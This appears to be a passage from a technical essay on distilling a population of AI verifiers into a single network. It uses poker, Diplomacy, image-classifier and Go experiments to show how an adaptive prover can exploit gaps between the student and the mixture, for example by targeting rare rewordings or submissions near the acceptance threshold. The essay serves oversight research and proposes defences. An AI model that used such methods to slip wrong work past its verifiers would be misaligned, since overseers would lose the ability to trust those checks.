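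*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) uses a different method to find the equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) tracks each action's regret, which is how much better it would have done than the player's actual strategy, and shifts play towards the actions with the most regret. As in fictitious play, the average strategy over all iterations converges to an equilibrium, but the latest strategy usually does not. The paper's neural version, Deep CFR, trains a new value network at each iteration to estimate these regrets. At the end, it trains one strategy network on stored action probabilities from every iteration, using squared error and giving iteration $t$ a weight of $t$.

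Deep CFR's strategy network has 98,948 parameters, although the test game, flop hold'em, has more than a billion distinct decision situations. Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game, compared with 47 for NFSP with the same architecture. Expert players typically win 40 to 60 thousandths of a big blind per hand in online high-stakes games of Limit Texas Hold'em. Errors in the value networks and the strategy network both contribute to Deep CFR's exploitability, so we can't tell from this result how much robustness was lost in distillation.

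*Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) isolated that loss by removing the student. The method stores all the value networks, draws one at the start of each game with probability proportional to its iteration number, and uses it for the whole game. If the value networks are accurate, this plays the exact average strategy, and an opponent cannot tell from the play that one network is making all the decisions. Steinberger also proved that Deep CFR's student can miss the true average even if it fits its training data perfectly, because a finite sample of past play may leave out some situations.

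Both methods used the same value networks in Steinberger's experiments, so differences between them come from the distillation step. In Leduc poker, his method had lower exploitability, even though he chose settings that favoured Deep CFR. It also won the direct matches in a larger game with five shared cards. In that game, he measured the student's error by summing the absolute differences between its action probabilities and those of the exact average over all actions.

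| Earlier decisions by the player | Mean difference | Probability on the wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.052 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.083 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 0.113 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.175 | 8.8% |

The last column is half the middle one, because every excess on one action has a matching shortfall on another. Errors grew about fifteenfold over a single game. Later situations are more varied and each occurs less often, so the student has fewer examples of each. Steinberger measured the differences only in games where the player followed the exact average strategy against a random opponent. An opponent that steered play towards unfamiliar situations might have exposed larger differences. A verifier that holds long conversations with provers could have the same weakness in later rounds.

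The loss also depends on the game. In a variant of Leduc with 12 card ranks and more betting, the two methods had similar exploitability in early iterations. Steinberger suggests that the equilibrium there is less sensitive to small changes in probability. In ordinary Leduc, with only three ranks, a slight deviation reveals a lot about a player's card.

Storing every network took little disk space in poker, where each one was under 400 kilobytes. *DREAM* (2020), which describes the same method, calls the extra disk space a minor drawback. But 180 verifiers with a billion parameters each would take 360 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Keeping a random subset of the networks saves space, but in Leduc poker it made exploitability level off and fluctuate, even with 1,000 networks.

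More recent comparisons raise doubts about whether a developer needs a population. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), NFSP typically had higher exploitability than generic policy-gradient methods, which train one randomized strategy directly. The population method PSRO was largely uncompetitive. However, *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) argues that a policy-gradient network keeps cycling around the equilibrium during training and that only its average over time converges. Both positions could be right if rewarding the network for staying random reduces the cycling enough in practice, which it may. Either way, the result is a single network that still randomizes when it plays.

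### Why average performance can hide the loss

Many distillation experiments measure the student's payoff against a fixed opponent. This can completely miss a student's failure to mix, because all the strategies a player mixes over in an equilibrium do equally well against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. In version A, a student that copied only verifier 1 would lose no payoff against that strategy, even though exploit 1 always gets past the student.

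In *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2021) measured only this kind of average payoff. Their method, Q-Mixing, trains a separate network against each opponent to estimate the value of every action, then averages the estimates, weighted by the probability of facing each opponent. The average is exact in a game with a single decision but approximate in longer games, because play reveals information about which opponent is present.

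Smith and colleagues then distilled the combination into a network the size of one of its members, with two hidden layers of 50 units. They reused the members' training data and converted the action values to probabilities, so the student could learn how close the actions were in value. The game was Gathering, in which two players compete for apples that regrow more slowly when few are left. With three opponents, the student matched its teacher's average return, with slightly higher variance.

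They did not measure exploitability, and Gathering is not zero-sum. The teacher was also a response to a mixture of opponents, not a mixture of the player's own strategies. The teacher's closest equivalent is the verifier Kirchner and colleagues trained against a mixture of provers, which also lacks the guarantee of a mixed equilibrium.

In *Conflux-PSRO*, Huang, Lian and colleagues (2025) came closer to distilling a player's own population. They trained a routing network to choose one of several earlier strategies at each decision, then distilled the router and those strategies into one network. This network learned from imitation, from the game's rewards, and from an added reward for differing from the rest of the population. The router chose among three earlier strategies in Leduc poker and five in Goofspiel, a bidding card game. Distillation slightly reduced the average payoff against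 the opponents' equilibrium mixture.

Huang and colleagues reported exploitability for the equilibrium mixture of the whole population after adding the student, but not for the student alone. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) distinguishes the exploitability of one strategy from that of a population, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members can achieve. Adding a member cannot increase the population's exploitability, because a mixture can give the new member zero weight. The population's exploitability can therefore be low even if the student is easy to exploit. *Fusion-PSRO* (2024), which combines past strategies to make new ones, also reports exploitability for the population's equilibrium mixture.

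*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurement of the students themselves. The teacher was a commercial poker solver for No-Limit Texas Hold'em, which supplied over 250 million decisions with a probability for every action. Some students were ordinary networks, and others were decision trees that follow a random path to a leaf that names a single action. The training loss combined the distance from the solver's probabilities with the loss in expected value.

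| Student | Approximate parameters | Distance from the solver | Value lost, % of the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer network, unprocessed game state | 2.6 million | 0.036 | 0.18 |
| Eight-layer network, solver summaries | 502,000 | 0.021 | 0.05 |
| Tree with dense routing | 19,000 | 0.031 | 0.12 |
| Tree limited to a few inputs per branch | 700 | 0.087 | 0.44 |

The distance is the absolute difference in probability, averaged over the available actions. Only the first student had to work from the game state alone. The last three received summaries derived from the solver's output, including estimates of future value, so they would still need the solver during play. Wang and colleagues describe the lost value as a measure of local fidelity, not exploitability, because it assumes the solver's value for each action stays the same.

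Wang and colleagues calculated exact exploitability only for two endgames that start after the last shared card. A tree free to use all its inputs was exploitable for 0.13% of the starting pot in one endgame and 0.15% in the other. The figures were 0.34% and 0.35% for a tree limited to five inputs per branch, and 0.86% and 0.36% for Deep CFR trained for 800 iterations on the same endgames. So a compact student can stay close to an equilibrium even against a best response. However, the team trained and selected the trees on the test endgames, and the trees still randomized. The results are therefore evidence of how well a small model can represent a mixture, not of how it handles new situations.

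Wang and colleagues also gave language models short rules extracted from a tree and asked them to predict the solver's probabilities for unseen hands. Across eight model configurations, the average distance from the solver fell from 0.211 to 0.100. The models named the solver's most probable action in 76.1% of cases, up from 57.2%. The experiment tested whether language models can describe a mixed strategy, but not whether they would be hard to exploit if they played it. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, the tree's loss against a fixed opponent was 0.058 per game on a scale from −1 to 1.

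### Single verifiers made from many

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* distills its weighted ensemble, Weaver, into a 400-million-parameter student that reads the question and answer together and learns to predict the ensemble's combined score. The student keeps 98.7% of the ensemble's accuracy at picking correct answers from a set of samples, while using a tiny fraction of the computation. Those samples come from a language model trying to solve the problem, not from a prover trained to fool the student. The result shows that one small network can replace many large ones in ordinary use, but how exploitable that network is remains unknown. The teacher was also a fixed combination of existing models rather than an equilibrium mixture, so even a perfect copy would not inherit an equilibrium's guarantees.

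In *WARM* (2024), short for weight-averaged reward models, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained network and averaged their weights. This produced one model of the original size without training a student. They then trained a language model on its scores for a summarization task, and the outputs won 79.4% of comparisons with those of a language model trained on a single reward model's scores. Unlike Weaver's test, this one involved an adaptive opponent, because the language model optimized its outputs after the reward model was fixed. But ordinary reinforcement learning is only one kind of attack, and a win rate does not measure exploitability.

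Averaging weights is different from averaging outputs. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* also draws this distinction for game strategies. For example, two small networks with two hidden units each can both output $\max(0,x)$, even though the first does the calculation in unit 1 and the second does it in unit 2.

| | Input weights | Output weights | Output at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
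| Network 2 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Average of the weights | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The two networks always agree, but averaging their weights gives a network that outputs 0 for every input. This kind of mismatch is less likely between models fine-tuned from the same starting point, because their weights stay close and corresponding units usually keep the same role. For small enough weight changes, a network's output is nearly linear in its weights, so averaging the weights gives almost the same result as averaging the outputs.

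That requirement limits the diversity of the population. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward-model ensembles were more robust when their members had different pretraining seeds, but such members lack the shared starting point that weight averaging depends on. Verifiers that restart from the same base model in every training round, as in Kim and Lee's system, would have that starting point. However, training each verifier against different exploits could move their weights too far apart for averaging to work. Averaging also preserves at most the mean score, so it loses the number of verifiers that would have rejected a submission.

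Reward-model distillation can also remove the separate verifier. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), Adam Fisch and colleagues trained a language model so that its preference for one answer over another matched the difference between a reward model's scores for the two. A more cautious version uses a family of reward models to avoid relying on any one of them. This transfers the judgement of several reward models to the model that writes the answers, but it does not produce a single verifier that a developer could deploy against other provers.

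## How an adversary exploits the difference between the distilled network and the mixture

A distilled network can agree with the mixture on nearly every test submission and still lose most of the mixture's robustness, because a prover can search for the submissions where the two differ most.

### The largest difference limits the loss

Let $a(x)$ be the mixture's acceptance rate for submission $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the rate the student predicts. Start with a student that still randomizes, accepting $x$ with probability $q(x)$ on each attempt. On a wrong submission, the mixture's payoff is its probability of catching it, $1-a(x)$, and the student's is $1-q(x)$. If the two rates never differ by more than $\Delta$, every wrong submission satisfies

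$$1-q(x) \;\ge\; 1-a(x)-\Delta \;\ge\; v-\Delta,$$

where $v$ is the value of the game. The second step holds because an equilibrium mixture catches every wrong submission with probability at least $v$. The student's exploitability is therefore at most $\Delta$. If the mixture itself has exploitability $e$ because its training was incomplete, the student's is at most $e+\Delta$. The same limit applies to any payoff between 0 and 1, because shifting the probability of a verdict by $\Delta$ changes the expected payoff by at most $\Delta$.

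When the verifier acts over several rounds, the differences can add up. A student whose probabilities are off by 0.01 in each of ten rounds can lose up to 0.10. In Steinberger's poker experiment, the probabilities the student put on wrong actions total about 23 percentage points over six decisions.

The bound is often pessimistic, because an error helps the prover only if the student accepts a wrong submission more often than the mixture does, and it lowers the guarantee only if the student's catch rate falls below $v$. In version A of the three-verifier example, $v$ is 2/3. If we add a fourth exploit that the mixture accepts 5% of the time and the student accepts 25% of the time, the student still catches it with probability 0.75, so this error of 0.20 doesn't lower the guarantee. The same error on exploit 1 lowers the guarantee from 0.67 to 0.47. If the student instead rejects correct answers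 too often, it hurts honest provers.

### A small average can hide a large difference

Distillation controls the average difference on the training inputs. Let $D$ be the distribution of those inputs and $\varepsilon$ the average of $|q(x)-a(x)|$ over $D$. If the prover's submissions follow another distribution $P$, in which no submission is more than $C$ times as frequent as in $D$, then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,|q(x)-a(x)| \;\le\; C\sum_x D(x)\,|q(x)-a(x)| \;=\; C\varepsilon.$$

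The factor $C$ measures how far the prover can concentrate on inputs that are rare in the training data.

Suppose the student copies version A's mixture perfectly, except on certain rewordings of exploit 1 that make up 0.15% of the training inputs. The mixture accepts these with probability 1/3, and the student always accepts them. Averaged over all training inputs, this difference of 2/3 is only 0.001. But a prover that sends only these rewordings makes them $1/0.0015 \approx 667$ times as frequent, which raises the average difference to $667 \times 0.001 \approx 2/3$ and lowers the catch rate from the mixture's 2/3 to 0.

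Ordinary testing can easily miss this, even though the prover has to find only one of the rewordings. A random test set of 1,000 submissions has a 22% chance of containing none of them, and one or two would barely change the average.

The average gives no bound for submissions with zero probability under $D$, because $C$ is then infinite. Nearly all possible 1,000-token texts fall into this category, so the student's robustness depends on how it generalizes. Weaver's student has passed only a test of average performance, which does not bound $\Delta$.

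### What a threshold does to the difference

A deterministic student compares its predicted rate with a threshold $t$. Its verdict differs from the exact threshold rule's only if $a(x)$ and $q(x)$ fall on different sides of $t$. An error smaller than the distance between $a(x)$ and $t$ therefore doesn't change the verdict, but a slightly larger one can make acceptance certain. The table shows four wrong submissions.

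| Mixture's acceptance rate | Student's rate | Mixture catches | Randomizing student catches | Student with threshold 0.5 catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.55 | always |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.60 | always |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | never |
| 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.45 | never |

An error of 0.02 in the third row lowers the catch rate from 0.51 to 0, while an error of 0.35 in the second row does no harm and disappears.

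The room for error is at most half the gap between the acceptance rates of wrong and correct submissions, which can be very small. If the mixture accepted one exploit 60% of the time and an unusual correct proof 64% of the time, the best threshold, 62%, would tolerate an error of only 2 percentage points. The prover can exploit a small error by looking for wrong submissions that already score close to the threshold and trying variations until one crosses it.

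When a developer uses the student's output directly as a training reward, no threshold removes small errors. If the student overestimates a submission's acceptance rate by 0.2, the language model receives 0.2 more reward for it than the mixture would have given.

### How closely students match their teachers

In practice, the differences are not small. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled an ensemble of five image classifiers (the teacher) into a single network (the student) with the same architecture as one member, using CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Even with the best of the methods they tried for varying the training images, the student chose the same class as the teacher on 86% of test images. Some of that agreement would have arisen anyway, because both were right on many of the same images. Students trained to copy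 a completely different teacher often agreed with the original one nearly as well.

A verifier with only two verdicts would probably agree with its teacher more often than a classifier with 100 classes would. But Stanton and colleagues also found poor agreement when they distilled classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative.

Students failed to match even teachers of exactly the same size, for which a perfect set of weights exists, so lack of capacity was not the main cause. In one such test, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. When the student started three eighths of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Training from a random start had failed to reach a good solution that existed. A developer who distills many verifiers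 into one cannot use the same fix, because they have no known solution to start near.

Adding synthetic images helped only partly, because the student then agreed with its teacher more often on test images but less often on the images used for distillation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students with the same architecture as their teacher never matched it completely. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation brings a student's answers closer to its teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning does, but that this closeness correlates only weakly with the student's performance. A student's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much it differs from its teacher.

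### Passing robustness from teacher to student

A student can inherit its teacher's weaknesses, acquire new ones, or both. The bound measures the new ones. An inherited weakness adds nothing to $\Delta$ because the teacher's guarantee already reflects it. Even a perfect copy would keep the weaknesses that the population's members share.

Researchers have studied this mostly in image classification. Early experiments suggested that distillation alone protected networks against attacks that follow gradients. According to *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then designed stronger attacks that distillation did not stop, and later research attributed robustness to adversarial training, with distillation passing it on. In 2020, Micah Goldblum and colleagues combined the two in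 adversarially robust distillation. At each training step, an attack alters the image to fool the student, and the student learns to match a robust teacher's probabilities despite the alteration.

A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used the same method to distill each of four robust teachers into a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

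| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Attacks on the student that also affect the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94 | 52.21 | 98% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.94 | 68% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38 | 41.08 | 15% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 44.07 | 20% |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student, which lost less than 5 points, while the student of the most robust teacher lost almost 30. Across several recent distillation methods, students of the last two teachers did worse on average than networks trained adversarially without a teacher.

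The last column gives the share of training images on which an attack made for the student also worked on the teacher. This share must include attacks that only lowered the teacher's confidence, since the first teacher withstands even attacks designed for it on 57% of test images. Where the share is low, the student has weaknesses that its teacher lacks. Lee and Chung attribute this to overconfident teachers, which still gave the right label a probability near 1 on images that fooled the student. When they mixed true labels into the second teacher's outputs to make it more confident, the student's predictions under attack became less stable. Their remedy gives less weight to images on which the attack does not also work on the teacher, and it outperformed earlier methods on three image datasets.

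*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, proposes a mechanism. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each of several architectures, using six training methods, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that none of the 60 could classify robustly. Out of 50,000 images, there were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. A large teacher can be confident about many of these images because it detects features that the student cannot represent. Lee and Chung prove, in a simplified two-layer model, that a confident teacher makes the student memorize noise in these images until the noise outweighs the robust features the student had learned. A teacher that is uncertain about the images avoids this.

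This does not contradict the finding of Stanton and colleagues that capacity mattered little, because they tested agreement on unaltered images, and robust classification requires more capacity. For a population of verifiers, the finding favours training on acceptance rates over majority labels, which assign full confidence even when the vote was close. But a population can also be unanimous about an exploit that the student is too small to recognize, and an accurate acceptance rate then does not keep the student from memorizing noise.

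Recent methods have continued to improve students. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) trains on two versions of each image, one altered to fool the student and one altered to suit the teacher. It reports higher AutoAttack accuracy than the other student methods it compared, on two datasets and with two student architectures. Comparing students with each other does not show how much of the teacher's robustness they keep. The teachers in the comparison were also single networks, so these experiments measure how well robustness transfers from one network to another, not from an equilibrium mixture to a network.

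### Copying a player that randomizes

Experiments with the board game Diplomacy come closer to distilling a mixed strategy. Seven players choose their moves secretly and reveal them at the same time, so a good player has to be unpredictable. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply with seven players, but researchers can still train an attacker against six copies of one strategy. An attacker no better than the copies would score 1/7, or 14.3%.

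*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, which computes an approximate equilibrium for each turn and samples its move from that equilibrium. Two of the world's best human players scored only 5.7% against six SearchBots. SearchBot took at least a minute per turn, which was too slow to train an attacker against, so the researchers trained a network to imitate its play. An attacker trained against this network scored at least 42%.

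The 5.7% and 42% figures come from different attackers, so the difference between them doesn't show how much imitation increased exploitability. The experts scored 22.5% against another network, which imitated human games, while a trained attacker scored at least 54% against it. Trained attackers evidently exploit a network much more than experts do in 35 games. Gray and colleagues think SearchBot is almost certainly much less exploitable than its copy, but no trained attacker faced SearchBot itself.

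In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) attacked networks and also the search-based players those networks were trained to imitate. For each, they reported how far the attacker's score exceeded 1/7.

| Training method | Network | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the latest network | 0.341 | 0.187 |
| Best response to the average of past networks | 0.411 | 0.271 |
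| Average of all past best responses | 0.364 | 0.373 |

The evidence on whether imitation loses robustness is mixed. In the first two rows, the target is a search step that improves on the network, so the gap is not due to imitation alone. Yet the strongest exploit found changed little during training, which suggests that the networks did not retain the robustness of the targets they copied. The third row, which is the closest to distilling a population, shows no loss under the strongest attack. But a weaker attack, which did not use the network's own evaluation of positions, scored 0.262 against the network and 0.156 against the target.

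All the networks were harder to exploit at a temperature of 0.5 than at low temperatures, where they almost always played their most probable move. In a game like this, making a student deterministic makes it easier to exploit, in addition to the harm from imperfect copying.

### Hardened Go programs against new opponents

The clearest tests of a single hardened network against new opponents come from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won 99.9% of games by tricking it into ending the game too early. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

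The researchers blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained a second attacker, which relied on KataGo misjudging large groups of stones that form a loop. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes KataGo far stronger than any human. It still won 72% of games against the unpatched program at 10 million positions per move. The attackers were poor players in general and lost to human amateurs.

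Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions based on the known attacks to its training. For the second, they trained a KataGo network over nine rounds. In each round, the network learned to beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker learned to beat the new network. For the third, they trained a program with a different architecture, a vision transformer. The table shows how new attackers fared.

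| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 (another attacker) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
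| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The network from the ninth round beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, usually losing only a few games in a hundred. It still lost to a separately trained attacker that had used less than 5% as much computation as the network. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same loop, so learning to stop known versions did not teach the network to defend against the loop in general. The defences did make attacks require more computation, and giving the network more search often helped.

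KataGo's losses cannot come from replacing a mixture with one network, because these experiments did not distill a mixture and because Go is a game of perfect information, in which an optimal player never needs to randomize. The losses show that a network can defeat every known attacker and still be easy for a new one to beat. A student distilled on the exploits of earlier provers could fail in the same way, but no comparable experiment has tested a distilled language-model verifier. Tseng and colleagues suggest that population methods such as PSRO might find and remove these weaknesses, but they did not test this.

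### Why a trained attacker gives only a lower bound

Training an attacker gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the verifier is, since an attacker may fail just because its training was too short or got stuck.

In the nine-round Go experiment, the attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the networks they trained against, which made those networks look robust. The attacker from round 9 then beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these networks were no more robust than the others, and that the attackers in those rounds had settled on strategies that further training did not improve. The same thing can happen in version A. If a student always accepts exploit 3 but copies the mixture on the other two, an attacker that finds only exploits 1 and 2 measures a catch rate of 2/3 and an exploitability of zero, when the true exploitability is 2/3.

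Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues proposed a general way to train such attackers with search and reinforcement learning in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). In small games, where they could calculate exploitability exactly, their estimates converged to the true value. In large games, the attacker learned to beat a version of AlphaZero, whose training recipe KataGo follows. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with moderate search. Accuracy in small games does not guarantee accuracy in large ones, where the attacker explores only a tiny share of the possible strategies.

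Comparing a student with its teacher is harder still. Suppose attackers reduce the student's catch rate to 0.40 and the mixture's to 0.60. The true loss from distillation could be smaller than the 0.20 difference, because a better attacker might have reduced the mixture's rate to 0.40 too. It could also be larger, because a better attack on the student might have reduced its rate to 0. Using the same attack method and budget on both makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the problem. The developer should also measure the final win rates on new games or submissions, because the best of many attackers looks more successful than it is on the sample used to choose it.

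### Training on the differences that an attacker finds

The most direct fix is to search for submissions that the student accepts more often than the mixture does, run the population on them, and add the results to the training data. The population provides the target for any text, so the search needs no answer key. In the earlier example, raising the share of the problematic rewordings from 0.15% to 10% of the data reduces the prover's factor $C$ from 667 to 10. If the student still accepted all of them, its average difference from the mixture would rise from 0.001 to 0.067, enough for the training loss to penalize the error noticeably.

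Robust distillation does this for images, where the attacker may make only small changes to a known picture. A prover can write a new argument, so the search is much less complete. For example, adding positions to KataGo's training stopped the original attack but not its variations. Students are also harder to fit to more varied data, and small ones may be unable to learn some examples robustly at all, according to experiments by Stanton and colleagues and by Lee and Chung.

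A more ambitious repair trains the student's weights $\theta$ to minimize the worst-case difference itself:

$$\min_\theta \max_x |q_\theta(x)-a(x)|.$$

If this maximum were known to be 0.05, the student's exploitability could not exceed the mixture's by more than 0.05. But a search gives only a lower bound on the maximum, so the guarantee is as uncertain as the search. The problem is also a new zero-sum game between the student and the searcher. If no single student can fit the mixture closely everywhere, the best solution may itself be a mixture of students.

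Matching the mixture everywhere also wastes capacity on differences that no prover can exploit. *ApproxED* (2023) avoids this by directly minimizing an estimate of exploitability. One of its two methods trains a function that predicts the opponent's best response to any strategy, and the other keeps an ensemble of responses. Both outperformed earlier methods in the continuous games tested, but games such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are far simpler than checking a proof. The estimate also still depends on the quality of the learned responses.

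### Reopening the training loop

The remaining option is to train a fresh prover against the finished student, retrain the student on the exploits it finds, and repeat. Before retraining, the developer should run each new exploit through the population. If the mixture catches the exploit with probability at least $v$, only the student needs correcting. If the mixture catches it less often, the population was incomplete, and the developer has to extend it by double oracle and distill again.

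This restarts the original training loop in a weaker form, because double oracle keeps every earlier verifier, while a single student can lose defences it has already learned. In version A, training on exploit 3 might make the student accept exploit 1 again, and the next prover would find that. Keeping all earlier exploits in the training data reduces this risk. The nine-round Go network kept its defences against earlier attackers, but new attackers still beat it.

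Searching for attacks takes most of the computation. In the Go experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, which limited how many different attacks the defender could learn from. Each new round of repair also requires the population to label what the attacker finds.
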